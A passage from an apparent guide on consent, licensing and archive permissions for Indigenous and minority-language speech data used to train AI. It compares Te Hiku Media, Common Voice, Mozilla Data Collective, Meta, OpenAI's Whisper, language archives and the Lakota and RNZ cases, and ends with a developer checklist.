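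The licence's flexibility creates other weaknesses. Te Hiku calls it a "living license" that it will change as necessary, and terms such as "tikanga" leave a lot to Te Hiku's judgement. As guardian, Te Hiku can therefore respond to uses nobody foresaw in 2018, including voice cloning. But an outside company can't tell from the text whether Te Hiku will approve its project, and contributors have to trust whoever runs Te Hiku in future.

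People could also dispute whose guardian Te Hiku is. It answers to five Far North iwi, but people from around the country read phrases for Kōrero Māori. Each speaker agreed individually, but a speaker's own iwi might think it should have been asked. This matters little for short phrases of ordinary speech, but it would matter more if Te Hiku used the recordings to imitate another region's dialect. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori specialist in data ethics, argues that discussions of Māori data sovereignty have relied on European ideas and neglected traditional Māori models of property. He has proposed five further licences based on Te Hiku's.

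Enforcement is the most serious problem. Kukutai points out that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. She concludes that the best defence against misuse "may well be Māori communities themselves". A signed agreement does not bind a stranger who finds a leaked copy of the recordings, although a claim for breach of confidence against the stranger might still succeed.

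### Common Voice and its public-domain recordings

Mozilla's Common Voice project began in 2017. Volunteers read short sentences aloud on its website, and other volunteers check that each recording matches its text. By December 2025 the collection of read speech contained 38,932 hours in 289 languages, of which volunteers had checked 25,886, according to Mozilla's *Release live* (2025). A newer collection contains spontaneous speech. Contributors are mostly unpaid, though Mozilla invited them in *Datasets, a Public API and more coming in 2025* (2025) to apply for honoraria to support their recording and outreach work.

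Mozilla released the recordings under CC0, a Creative Commons tool for giving up copyright and related rights as far as the law allows. Anyone, from a student in Kinshasa to the largest company in the world, may copy, alter or sell CC0 material without asking permission, signing anything or giving credit. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective Redefines How AI Data Is Created* (2025) lists things people have built with Common Voice, including software that detects faked audio and a chatbot that helps women in the Democratic Republic of Congo understand their land rights.

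Generative AI made some contributors less happy with this arrangement. SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* (2026) reports that communities that had contributed enthusiastically began to ask who benefits when a few secretive companies absorb open datasets. Some still wanted full openness, while others wanted more control, more transparency or payment. The article relies on an interview with the head of Mozilla's new data platform, who has a reason to say this demand exists. However, Te Hiku had raised the same worry years earlier.

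Since October 2025, Mozilla Foundation has distributed Common Voice only through its new platform, Mozilla Data Collective, where downloaders must first create an account and accept the platform's terms. Communities can also choose other licences for data they release there. In a 2025 notice to contributors, Mozilla mentioned custom licences and Creative Commons licences that require credit.

Very little changes for data that Mozilla had already released under CC0. The same notice confirms that existing datasets keep that status, which nobody could reverse anyway. Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Use* (2025) forbid downloaders to identify the speakers, a useful protection that CC0 does not provide. They also forbid hosting a dataset elsewhere unless its own licence allows it, as CC0 does. People who downloaded Common Voice before the move never agreed to these terms and are free to pass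 on their copies.

Suppose a woman read sentences for Common Voice in 2021 and would now prefer companies to pay. She can put stricter terms on new recordings, but her old ones stay free under CC0. If her language has few speakers, the old release may contain most of the recorded speech a company needs, so her community has less to bargain with. A community should therefore think carefully before making its first release under CC0, even if the project seems small.

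### What Mozilla Data Collective lets communities control

In May 2026 Mozilla Data Collective became a separate British social enterprise with a commitment of up to $10 million from its parent foundation. By then more than 190 organisations had shared over 600 datasets on it, including oral histories in Mada, a language of Cameroon, according to Mozilla Foundation (2026). The foundation also announced a feature that lets uploaders see who wants a dataset and why, and approve or refuse each request before any download.

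The platform added payments on 30 July 2026. Uploaders can set a price and keep the whole licence fee, while the platform charges downloaders a separate 5 per cent, so a buyer pays $10,500 for a dataset that a community prices at $10,000. According to SiliconANGLE, contributors can also set other conditions, such as allowing only research or education, or limiting access to certain countries.

These tools give control to whoever uploads the data, and that may not be the community. The Maya and Wet'suwet'en disputes show how hard it can be to find the right body to ask, and a website can't do that for the uploader. Pangeanic, a language-technology company, wrote that it had joined several other data suppliers as an early provider of paid datasets. Such a supplier may have paid its speakers fairly without consulting their community. Mozilla Data Collective's *Data Provider Terms of Use* (2025)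 requires uploaders to promise that they have all the necessary permissions and collected the data ethically, but it does not specifically require collective consent.

The provider terms also leave most of the enforcement to the uploader. The licence is a contract between uploader and downloader, and if a downloader breaks it, the uploader can seek a remedy only from that downloader. Mozilla may close the offender's account but accepts no duty to monitor what people do with the data. At its launch the platform listed technical safeguards, including watermarks and tags that differ for each user. These might show which account a leaked copy came from, but a small community would still have to find a lawyer and pay for the case.

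Data stored on the platform's servers comes under an exclusive hosting licence by default, so a community that also wants to offer the recordings from its own archive should opt out when it uploads them. The terms also prohibit data that someone could use to create biometric identifiers, unless the uploader has written approval. The terms list voice recordings among the kinds of data the platform is for, but software can identify people by voice, so an uploader should ask Mozilla how the rule applies.

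### Meta's paid recordings for Omnilingual ASR

To build Omnilingual ASR, Meta needed recordings in many languages that had none, so it commissioned outside contractors and local organisations to find and pay native speakers. Keren and colleagues describe a target of ten speakers for each of roughly 350 to 400 languages, with one hour from each speaker. Some languages fell short because the recruiters could not find enough people in time, while in others a few people recorded more than an hour each. The released dataset covers over 300 languages, with about ten hours each on average.

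The team wanted natural speech, so it gave speakers questions to answer instead of sentences to read. It wrote more than 1,500 prompts, such as whether a few close friends are better than many acquaintances, in English and six other widely used languages. That was far more than anyone could answer in an hour, and speakers could skip questions they found uncomfortable or dull. The team also told speakers not to reveal anything that could identify a person. Speakers were free to wander from the subject. One began by imagining life as a bird and ended by describing in detail how local species nest.

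This freedom produces better training data than a list of sentences, but it makes the content harder to control. Nothing suggests that the speaker who described birds' nests revealed anything restricted, but another might tell a family story or a seasonal one without thinking about where the recording will go. Keren and colleagues list errors of sound and transcription from their quality checks, such as long silences, crowing roosters and mismatched text. Their checkers rejected recordings with singing in the background because it spoils the audio. To protect restricted knowledge, a project would also need someone from the community to listen for it before release.

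For 206 languages, the team also asked speakers recruited by a different contractor whether a small sample was in the language on its label, and found mistaken labels in 20 of the languages. Neighbouring peoples may use similar names for their languages, or several names for one. A developer that confuses two languages may also ask the wrong people for permission.

Individual speakers gave consent in this project. Keren and colleagues stress partnership with communities, but their account of how the team collected the recordings mentions no approval by a community's own institutions for the recording or its release. The speaker's own agreement may be enough for answers to questions about friendship. It is a weaker basis for permanently publishing a language's first speech dataset online, because that also affects people who took no part. Speakers should also know that current software can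 imitate a voice from an hour of clear speech.

Meta released the models under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence, but the recordings under the Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY 4.0). Anyone may use the recordings, including commercially, as long as they give credit. Like Wikimedia's licences, CC BY is irrevocable, so Meta could remove a speaker's recordings from its own site but could not recall other people's copies.

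The commissioned recordings, a little over 3,000 hours, were also a very small part of the speech used to build the system. Before training the system to transcribe, Meta trained its underlying speech model on 4.3 million hours of audio without transcripts. Nobody had identified the language in 460,000 of those hours, and Keren and colleagues describe much of the 4.3 million only as an internal collection. Meta's care with its paid speakers is therefore little evidence of how it obtained most of the speech it used.

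Because Omnilingual ASR is openly released, a community can download it, give it a handful of recordings with transcripts, and get usable transcription in a language that Meta never included. The results are not as good as full training would give, but the smallest models run on cheap devices, so the community doesn't have to send its recordings to Meta. Te Hiku has also relied on open software. It built its first recogniser with Mozilla's open-source DeepSpeech and later ones with an open-source toolkit from Nvidia.

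Meta gave money to a Mozilla fund that helped more than 170 language communities join Common Voice. It also used Common Voice recordings to train Omnilingual ASR, and it did not have to ask the volunteers because the recordings were released under CC0.

### African licences with different terms for different users

Some African researchers have looked for terms of use that fall between Te Hiku's case-by-case approval and Common Voice's complete openness. They want students and start-ups in Africa to use recordings of African speech freely, but do not want wealthy foreign companies to take the recordings on the same terms and give nothing back.

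Legal researchers at the University of Pretoria developed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, which gives freer terms to users in Africa and other developing countries. Users in wealthier countries are expected to share benefits with the people who supplied the data. In 2025, Mozilla named it as an example of the custom licences that Common Voice communities might choose.

The Esethu Framework, which the South African company Lelapa AI and its research partners published in 2025, takes a similar approach and also uses licence fees to help create more data. Its licence gives African organisations easier access and charges other commercial users. The researchers tested the framework by recording native speakers of isiXhosa, one of South Africa's official languages, and showed that the recordings were good enough to train speech recognisers.

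Charging some users and not others reduces an important drawback of restriction, because the people most likely to build something for local speakers can still do so. But it is hard to sort users into those who should pay and those who shouldn't. An American company may have a subsidiary in Nairobi, a Nigerian start-up may have mostly foreign investors, and a university in Ghana may work on a project funded by a foreign technology company. A good licence has to set terms for each case, and someone has to check that users describe themselves accurately.

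Location is also a poor guide to whether a user will respect a particular community. Many African minorities have had their worst disputes with their own governments or with companies from a larger neighbouring group, and a licence that favours African users would also favour those governments and companies. A regional licence can set the price, but these communities still need to decide for themselves whether to record at all.

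The table compares the main terms. The last column describes the general approach of the African licences, since their details differ.

| | Te Hiku Media | Common Voice under CC0 | Mozilla Data Collective | Omnilingual ASR recordings | African tiered licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Te Hiku, as guardian | Each volunteer, once | The uploader | Each speaker on recording; Meta on release | The dataset's owner |
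| Who may use the data | Those Te Hiku approves | Anyone | Those who meet the uploader's terms | Anyone who gives credit | Different users on different terms |
| Commercial use | Only with approval and for the benefit of Māori | Yes | If the uploader allows it | Yes | Easier for African users |
| Payment | Benefits return to the community and language | None for the data; some honoraria | Uploader keeps the full fee; downloader pays 5 per cent more | A payment to speakers for recording | Money or other benefits from wealthier users |
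| Withdrawal | Te Hiku can end access to its tools | No recall of released copies | Uploader can refuse new requests; existing copies depend on the licence | No recall of released copies | Depends on the agreement; copies are hard to recall |
| Enforcement | Te Hiku, through contracts | Almost nothing to enforce | Uploader; Mozilla can close accounts | Little beyond the duty to give credit | The dataset's owner |

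### The costs of restriction and of openness

Restricting access means that fewer people use the data. A linguist in Auckland who wants to study vowel length in te reo can't simply download Te Hiku's recordings, and a rival team can't easily check the accuracy Te Hiku reports. Restriction can also hurt the community itself. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* acknowledges that people who withhold knowledge to protect it may also keep it from their own members, and so interrupt its transmission.

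Answering requests also takes staff. In 2024 Te Hiku had 11 people working on data science, nine of them Indigenous. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) says that the team cannot respond to all the requests it receives and gives priority to Indigenous communities and those who support them. This is a sensible order, but a well-meaning outsider may wait a long time. If every language had its own licence and committee, a developer covering 300 languages would have to negotiate 300 agreements. Many developers would leave out the smallest languages, because those agreements would bring in the fewest users.

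Restricting a dataset has even greater drawbacks if the restriction fails. A company can train on the dataset in private, and this is difficult to prove from the finished model. The community then loses the benefits of open research while a dishonest company uses the recordings anyway. This is a reason to restrict fewer recordings and protect them better, for example by keeping the most sensitive ones off any platform that allows downloads.

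Open access costs less to run, but its harms are permanent and affect some people more than others. Anyone may use the recordings, but the companies with the most computing power can do the most with them. Speakers can't take their recordings back when the technology changes, and few people who read sentences for a speech recogniser in 2018 would have expected convincing copies of ordinary people's voices within a few years. The community also can't withhold the recordings from a company that treats it badly.

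A community has a strong reason to start with restricted access and review it after a year or two, because it can open a dataset later but cannot close one that is already public. The risk is that a closed collection may disappear if the organisation that keeps it runs out of money, whereas thousands of people may hold copies of an open one. A community with a reliable archive can safely wait before deciding whether to open its dataset. If the only copy is on one hard drive, the community should first arrange for a trusted institution to keep a second copy under the same restrictions.

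It also helps to decide separately whether to share the software, the trained model and the recordings. The code for a speech recogniser contains no information about who spoke. Sharing the trained model gives people a useful tool without giving them the recordings, but others could use it to transcribe more speech and build datasets, so Te Hiku forbids that use. The recordings are the most sensitive of the three, and developers often ask for them first.

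Open release is reasonable for ordinary sentences in a language with many thousands of speakers, if the community's institutions have agreed and everyone understands that release is permanent. The community should at least ask for credit. The case for controlled access is much stronger for elders' voices, free conversation or a language with only a few dozen speakers, because people may recognise each speaker and nobody can be sure what speakers will say. The developer can still offer to build the tool and leave the recordings with the community.

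Most communities could not copy Te Hiku's arrangement without help. Te Hiku had a radio station that local people had trusted for decades, a large archive, government grants and eight powerful Nvidia processors in its own building. More money for small languages is now coming. Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, reports that 60 partners, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, have joined an effort to reach more than three billion people over five years. In September 2026 the partners were still working out how to govern the effort. They could require each project to get a community's agreement before recording, and pay for archivists and lawyers as well as recording equipment.

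## Using existing recordings and language archives

For many small languages, the largest collection of recorded speech is in a language archive, usually kept by a university, library or broadcaster. Access to an archive may save a developer years of recording, and the voices can include fluent speakers who died long ago. But most of the speakers were recorded before anyone trained speech models on such material, and an archive can pass on only the permission it received.

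### How an archive gets its permission

An archive normally deals with a depositor, often the linguist or anthropologist who made the recordings. If anyone wrote down the speaker's own consent, it is in a separate form that the depositor may not have given to the archive, and the community may not have signed anything.

AILLA, the Archive of the Indigenous Languages of Latin America at the University of Texas, accepts material from people who took part in making it, got the right to deposit it from its creator, or inherited it. A linguist's daughter who inherited tapes could therefore deposit them without having met the people recorded on them. The depositor lets AILLA publish the material, send copies to other archives, and allow others to use it for research, education and "other reasonable non-commercial purposes", subject to the access conditions set for the deposit.

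Those conditions usually set different levels of access. According to ELAR's *How to use the archive*, the Endangered Languages Archive in Berlin has three: open to anyone, open to registered users, and open only to people who have requested and received access. Each collection has a steward responsible for it. AILLA has also let depositors, creators and communities protect an item with a password or a date on which it becomes public. A date suits a linguist who wants to publish first, but it is a poor way to protect a song that only some people may hear, because the custom restricting the song still applies after that date.

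Suppose a woman signed a form in 1985 that let a linguist use her stories for research and teaching, and the linguist deposited the tapes in an archive twenty years later. The linguist may own the copyright in the recordings, but the woman still agreed only to research and teaching. A university that trains a speech recogniser to make the collection searchable can fairly argue that this is the sort of research she had in mind, but a company that trains a commercial voice on her stories can't make that argument.

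Holding everyone to the exact words of the form would also stop people from using a new tool to transcribe the speaker's tapes for her grandchildren, which she might well have wanted. An old form is useful evidence of a speaker's wishes, but her family and community have to help decide about uses that nobody foresaw when it was written. In Australia, the 2020 research code from AIATSIS, the national institute for Indigenous studies, covers work on existing collections as well as new fieldwork, so a university still has to ask before using old tapes.

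### What archives allow AI developers to do

Archives have only begun to write rules for AI. PARADISEC, an Australian-run archive of recordings from the Pacific and nearby regions, has a specific clause in its *Access Conditions* for companies that want to use the archive. The *ELP Statement on Our Use of AI Tools* forbids AI training on anything hosted by the Endangered Languages Project, a US non-profit. The general terms of ELAR and AILLA do not mention AI, so their older limits apply.

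| Archive | Rule on AI | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| PARADISEC | Companies with approved access to password-protected data may use it to develop algorithms, such as speech recognisers, but may not include the data in models | Generally non-commercial use, with credit; uploads only to online services that will not keep the data |
| ELAR | None in its general terms | Non-commercial private research or education; other uses need written agreement from the steward and any other rights holders |
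| AILLA | None in its general terms | No commercial use or derived works without legal authorisation; respect for cultural protocols |
| Endangered Languages Project | No training of language models or other AI models | The project does not mine language data with AI itself |

PARADISEC's clause is the most detailed, but it leaves open whether a model "includes" recordings that were used only to adjust its weights. On a strict reading, a company may use the recordings to test or design an algorithm but not to train a model that it keeps. On a looser reading, it may train a recogniser as long as nobody can extract the recordings from it. A developer should ask PARADISEC in writing which reading is right, and follow the strict one until it answers.

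The rule on uploads will affect more people. PARADISEC allows users to send data to OpenAI, Rev-AI and similar services only through a connection that explicitly permits non-storage. A student who uploads a recording to an ordinary chatbot for a quick transcript could break this rule without intending to train a model.

An earlier version of AILLA's conditions ruled out all commercial use. A later version allows it with legal authorisation, such as a licence from the rights holder, and adds a duty to respect cultural protocols. Both versions accept fair use under American law as a ground for making derived works. A developer in the United States might therefore argue that training is fair use and needs no permission, although the separate limit on commercial use would still apply. AILLA's *Using and Citing* asks people to get permission before making any derivative, which is a better guide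 to what the archive wants.

Click-through terms of use bind the people who accept them, but crawlers bypass that step. *Seeking Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of Data Scraping* (2026), a paper about the Digital Archive of Indigenous Language Persistence, observes that the extraction of data for language models affects every digital archive. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (Pine, 2026), a statement from the Endangered Languages Project and other bodies, advises communities to publish terms of use, add technical barriers to scraping, and consider taking some material out of public view. Removing material from public view also shuts out learners who used to find it by searching.

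Other institutions have focused on material that is not yet online. University of Virginia Library's *Protecting what remains* describes a rule for models whose training on an item cannot be undone. Before such a model uses an item, the archive should know the item's provenance, secure meaningful attribution, and hold an enforceable power to halt further use. No archive can halt the use of downloaded weights, so the rule would seem to exclude most open-weights models. *The University of Virginia Archival AI Protocol* also offers sample clauses for deeds of gift and contracts with vendors. Such clauses let future depositors decide whether to allow training when they deposit their recordings, so that archivists don't have to guess their wishes decades later.

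### Whisper and the 1,381 hours of Māori

OpenAI released its speech recogniser Whisper in September 2022. The accompanying paper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), describes training on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. OpenAI counted 1,381 of those hours as Māori and 338 as Hawaiian. The Māori audio was only 0.2 per cent of the total, but it was more than four times what Te Hiku Media had collected in its ten-day campaign.

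The true amount of Māori audio may be smaller, because some of the recordings could be mislabelled. OpenAI used software to identify the language of each recording, and its researchers found that much of the audio labelled as Welsh was English. Te reo speakers could have checked a sample in an afternoon, so there are practical as well as moral reasons to ask a community.

Four members of Te Hiku's team responded early in 2023 with *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). They noted that critics had focused on image generators that copied artists' work and had paid little attention to Whisper. In a blog post with the same title, the programmer Willison (2023) highlighted their main questions: where the developers got their Indigenous data, who gave them access to it, and who gave them the right to make a derived work from it and release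 that work openly.

*Cultural Case Study*, a teaching resource on Māori data sovereignty, reproduces more of the essay. Te Hiku's team inferred that OpenAI had scraped the audio, since the paper did not list the sources. They argued that Whisper's openness mainly benefits outside companies, which is also the argument behind the Kaitiakitanga licence. They warned that authoritarian governments could adapt the model to spy on Indigenous groups. They also said that only Māori should sell Māori language as a service, because non-Māori had once tried to make the language extinct, and that Māori should decide whether Apple's assistant Siri speaks it.

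The claim about sales is the most open to dispute. Read broadly, it would mean that a non-Māori teacher could not charge for lessons, and it faces the usual objections to the idea that anyone can own a language. The warning about surveillance describes something governments could do with any good speech recogniser. The questions about source and authority don't depend on either point, and OpenAI could have answered them without accepting the rest of the argument.

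A discussion on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, shows that those questions were modest. In *Māori language governance & removal*, mmitchell proposed removing Māori from Whisper's training data, and a Hugging Face employee replied that only OpenAI had the dataset. Mahelona explained that Te Hiku wanted to know what data OpenAI had used, where it came from and how the company got it, and was not asking for the data itself. Mahelona also asked about FLEURS, a separate set of recordings in about a hundred languages. The employee could answer that question by pointing to a public paper. Native speakers had read translated sentences aloud for the recordings, which OpenAI had used to test Whisper, not to train it.

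According to a summary in Best of AI's *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, Te Hiku then fine-tuned Whisper for te reo and New Zealand English, using recordings it governs under its Kaitiakitanga licence. The word error rate fell significantly, and the new version added punctuation and followed the speakers' exact words more closely.

The team still decided not to use the model in production, citing the ethics of how OpenAI had obtained its data and the possible harm to Indigenous languages. A product built on Whisper would have depended on speech that, in Te Hiku's view, nobody had the right to take. Te Hiku was able to refuse because it already had its own speech recogniser. A community without one might reasonably choose to use Whisper, and it would be unfair to treat that choice as approval of the scraping.

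OpenAI's researchers reported that Whisper worked much better in languages with more training data, and suggested collecting more speech in rarer languages. On Common Voice recordings, Whisper's large-v2 version got 34.2 per cent of words wrong in Welsh and 5.6 per cent in Spanish. Better coverage would help speakers of small languages, but that does not explain why OpenAI could not name its sources.

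The company did not reply to a reporter's questions about the dispute for Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* in April 2023. Its website offered only a general statement about working with industry and policymakers on trustworthy AI. Peter-Lucas Jones told Context that generative AI could "absolutely assist" in reviving languages, but that it was concerning to see a non-Māori organisation release a model using the Māori language. Te Hiku had turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data.

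OpenAI does not appear to have answered the questions publicly since then. According to *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values*, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity could all converse fluently in standard te reo by May 2026, and Keegan still objected to how companies had obtained the data.

### The Lakota Language Consortium

A permission problem can also arise when an organisation knows its speakers well and pays them. The Lakota Language Consortium, a non-profit, began working with Lakota elders in 2005 on a dictionary and teaching materials. It paid them for their time "in exchange for exclusive rights to publish what they shared", according to an NBC News report summarised in Newser's *Language Preservationist Banished by Sioux Elders*. Most of the material came from elders on the Standing Rock Reservation.

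One of those elders was Delores Taken Alive. After her death, her grandson Ray, a schoolteacher, asked the consortium's head linguist, Jan Ullrich, for recordings of her. Ray told ICT (*Standing Rock to sue to gain Lakota language materials*) that Ullrich had said he could not share them without a grant. "Why would you need (money) to give someone recordings of their grandmother speaking?" he asked. Ray began posting his own daily lessons, based on what she had taught him and on other elders' knowledge, and later received a notice of copyright infringement.

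Taken Alive and his allies believe that the language and the elders' stories belong to the Lakota, no matter who recorded them. In the Lakota Language Reclamation Project's *Ochethi Shakowin Data Sovereignty*, a writer describes making an online lesson from the consortium's grammar book because they regarded its contents as the people's own intellectual property. Myles's *Uŋktómi & the Copyrights of the Dakota/Lakota Language* reproduces a statement in which Taken Alive called for royalties for elders and communities whenever outsiders profit. He also said that outsiders should not be able to pass the data on to other outsiders as they please.

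The consortium says it paid elders for their work, produced books that people wanted, and had to cover the costs. It rejected the idea that charging money made the project part of colonisation. Ullrich, a Czech linguist who has spoken Lakota for about 40 years, publicly praised Delores Taken Alive's contribution to the dictionary. Copyright in a textbook is normal and does not stop anyone from speaking or teaching the language. Without some income or grants, a small non-profit could not have edited a large dictionary.

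These points are a much stronger justification for charging for a book than for keeping recordings of a woman's voice from her family. Copying a recording costs almost nothing, and a relative listening at home does not compete with the dictionary. *Speaking Authorship*, a law review article, adds that the consortium had used millions of dollars in federal grants that could have gone to Indigenous-led organisations. On that view, the public and the elders had already contributed much of what the work needed.

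In 2022 the Standing Rock Sioux Tribal Council banished the consortium from the tribe's land, a step that Brewer (2022), reporting for NBC News, called rare and severe. The tribe also planned to sue for the materials. But Lakota people are on both sides of the dispute. Alex Fire Thunder, an Oglala Lakota, discussed the banishment on Native America Calling that June and later became the consortium's director. According to *Follow Up to Lakota Language Consortium Story*, which summarises a 2024 NPR podcast, Fire Thunder and Taken Alive both want the language to survive but disagree about who may use it and how.

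The dispute was about books and recordings, not AI, but it is relevant to developers because an exclusive right to publish looks like a strong claim of ownership. An organisation in the consortium's position could sign a training licence, and the contract might well be valid, but the developer would still be using speech that a tribal government was trying to recover. Elders who sold the right to publish what they shared had probably imagined a dictionary, so a developer should not assume that they had also sold the right to train a model.

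### Bible recordings

Religious organisations have recorded the Bible in more than a thousand languages, including many with almost no other published speech. These recordings are unusually convenient for developers because the exact words are already in print. Software can match each verse to its audio, a process known as forced alignment, and turn an hour of reading into hundreds of labelled clips.

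In 2019, Alan Black of Carnegie Mellon University published the CMU Wilderness corpus, which provides speech data for about 700 languages. He used existing recordings from Bible.is, the platform of the Christian ministry Faith Comes By Hearing. Black shared the software and the alignments between audio and text, but users had to download the audio from the platform. This avoided redistributing the ministry's recordings, but it didn't inform the people who had read the texts aloud about how their voices were being used.

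*Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech project gathered 55,000 hours of New Testament readings in 1,362 languages from Faith Comes By Hearing and two other sites. Where the researchers also had the text, they cut the audio into verses of about 12 seconds each and discarded clips that a test recogniser could not transcribe acceptably. That left 44,700 hours in 1,107 languages, about 40 hours each. They used the clips to train one recogniser for all of those languages and a separate synthetic voice for each.

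Across 54 languages in a standard test, Meta's speech recogniser made fewer than half as many word errors as Whisper. Meta's researchers also consulted Christian ethicists, who thought most Christians would not find the New Testament too sacred for machine learning. But even if the text is suitable for training, the people recorded reading it aloud may not have agreed to that use.

Pine and the First Peoples' Cultural Council, which supports First Nations languages in British Columbia, object to how Meta got the recordings. According to their statement, Meta scraped the ministry's data in apparent violation of its terms, built synthetic voices for four Indigenous languages in Canada, and released them without the speakers' knowledge or permission. They also say Meta consulted no Indigenous communities or speakers first. Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku contributed to the statement, so it is not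 independent of the Whisper dispute. When describing the dataset, Pratap and colleagues name their sources but mention no licence from them.

The readers knew that strangers would hear them, but they may not have foreseen this use. *MaSS* (2019), which describes another corpus made from Bible.is, reports that only native speakers take part and that producers sometimes add background music after talking to the community. A reader who volunteers for such a project presumably wants as many people as possible to listen, but she expects them to hear scripture in her voice. A recogniser at least doesn't let anyone make her voice say something else.

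Meta built synthetic voices from religious recordings that nearly always have a single reader, and it chose one recording per dialect or script for each voice to avoid adding other speakers. The voice for a small language may therefore be a copy of one man or woman whom everyone in the area can recognise. Someone could use that voice to preach another religion, and even a reader who knew the recording would go online had little reason to expect this.

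*OpenBibleTTS* (2026) avoids one of these problems because its researchers had the publisher's permission. They built voices in 37 languages from the Open Bible platform, where Bible-translation organisations publish recordings under a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-SA, which lets anyone adapt and sell the material if they give credit and share adaptations on the same terms. The licence does not show whether each person recorded reading aloud agreed to a synthetic voice, which would have to be checked in the readers' own agreements.

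Unlike most archive recordings, scripture readings seldom contain restricted community knowledge, so a speech recogniser trained on them is unlikely to reveal a ceremony. A developer could keep much of the benefit by using these recordings for speech recognition and asking each reader, or the reader's family, for permission before synthesising the reader's voice.

### The Radio New Zealand agreement

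RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, has let Te Hiku use historical te reo recordings to improve its speech tools. RNZ had shared its archive with other media before, but never for AI development. RNZ's recordings are in the care of Ngā Taonga Sound & Vision, an archive with the world's largest collection of historical Māori-language recordings.

RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) sets out how the agreement came about. RNZ and Te Hiku signed an agreement in principle in December 2023. Ngā Taonga then consulted Māori, through an online meeting and direct conversations with individuals and iwi. The three organisations settled on four conditions:

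- Nobody may make money from access to the recordings.
- Te Hiku receives only material that RNZ has already broadcast and that carries no restrictions.
- Nobody may rebroadcast the recordings or reuse them in any way outside the agreement.
- A review will check whether the tools handle dialects better and transcribe accurately, especially names that people no longer use.

RNZ began with a selection from a collection already open to the public. Earlier publication was one factor in deciding which recordings were suitable, but the organisations still asked before using them. Limiting the first batch to these recordings also let everyone see how the arrangement worked before anything more sensitive was involved.

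The review is unusual, and it is valuable because wrongly transcribed names, like the *wh* fault that Te Hiku's specialists caught, may not show in the overall error rate. The name of an ancestor or a place may be what a family most wants to find. Honiana Love, the chief executive of Ngā Taonga, said that families often ask for transcripts and that earlier trials had shown the tool was useful for cataloguing. RNZ also planned to use Te Hiku's software in its own work. The people who supplied the recordings would therefore benefit, even though nobody was paying for the recordings.

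The conditions do not specify what happens to a trained model if the agreement ends, or whether the ban on making money from access also covers a later product that the recordings helped to improve. The speakers agreed to a broadcast, and many can no longer be asked about other uses. Māori were consulted after RNZ and Te Hiku had agreed in principle, but they still had a say before the final conditions were settled, something Whisper's developers never offered them.

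Some archives may not need to supply training data. The University of Auckland's *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* (2024) describes Te Hiku's work with the Archive of Māori and Pacific Sound to transcribe te reo recordings. A trained speech recogniser can transcribe a recording without using it as training data. If the software runs on the archive's own computers and keeps no copies, the archive gets a searchable collection and gives up very little.

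### A checklist for a developer offered an archive

An archive's offer usually arrives as one contract for a whole collection, but the permissions inside it vary from tape to tape. Before accepting, a developer should do the following:

1. **Read the original papers.** Ask for the deposit agreement, the speakers' consent forms and the access conditions of each collection, as well as the archive's general terms.
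2. **Name the use.** Ask separately about transcribing the tapes, training a recogniser, making a synthetic voice and training a general model.
3. **Find the people.** Contact the depositor or steward and the speakers or their families, and follow the six steps for community consent.
4. **Let the community listen first.** People with the right to hear the material should sort it before any file leaves the archive. Exclude tapes that nobody suitable has been able to check.
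5. **Return copies before training.** Give families and communities the recordings without charge and without making them agree to anything.
6. **Settle the model's future in writing.** Besides any limits on transfer and open weights, state who owns the model and what happens to it when the agreement ends.
7. **Test it with the right speakers.** Pine's statement includes a list of ten questions for technology companies, one of which is how a company knows that its speakers have the authority to verify information for their community.
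8. **Publish the sources.** For each language, report the hours used, where they came from and who agreed, so that nobody has to infer it as Te Hiku did.

Even a complete consent form may not cover training. A developer should stop and ask again if it finds any of these signs:

- The speaker recorded for a particular audience, such as a congregation, a school or her own grandchildren.
- The licence allows only non-commercial use, and the developer plans a product or will pass the model to a company that does.
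- The depositor inherited the tapes and has never spoken to the people on them.
- A restriction ended because a date passed, and nobody asked the community whether the material should become public.
- The depositor holds exclusive rights, but the community or a speaker's family is disputing them.
- One recognisable person supplied most of the speech, and the developer wants to make a synthetic voice.
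- The archive cannot say what is on the tapes, or offers thousands of them under a single signature.

If nobody can resolve these doubts, the developer can still offer the archive a transcription tool and leave the recordings where they are.

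## Marking, excluding and removing material in training data

A developer who licenses recordings from an archive can read the accompanying forms, but one who trains on scraped web pages has only what the crawler copied. A community's conditions protect its knowledge in scraped data only if they stay attached to the text and someone acts on them.

Suppose an archive holds the transcript of a story that only women of one community may hear. The community has marked the archive's record to say so, and readers must log in to see the text. But years ago a researcher posted a copy on a university web page without noting the restriction. The table shows what can happen to the restriction as the text makes its way into a model.

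| Stage | Where someone could read the condition | How it disappears | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | The catalogue record | Nobody wrote it down when the tape arrived | The archive, through its login |
| Web page | A note, icon or link beside the text | Someone reposts the text alone | The owner of each site |
| Crawling | The site's opt-out signal | The crawler ignores it, or finds a copy on a site without one | Whoever runs the crawler |
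| Cleaning | Any note still next to the text | Software deletes notes, icons and links | The developer |
| Filtering | Lists of excluded sites; the wording of the text itself | The filter looks for something else, such as obscenity | The developer |
| Training | Nowhere, except as more words to predict | The weights keep no record of sources | The developer, by leaving the file out |
| Use | The developer's rules on output | A user rewords the request or runs the model without the rules | The host, for the copies it runs |

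The login protects the archive's copy fairly well. The researcher's copy is never marked, so a developer could exclude it only by recognising the text itself.

### Labels and Notices

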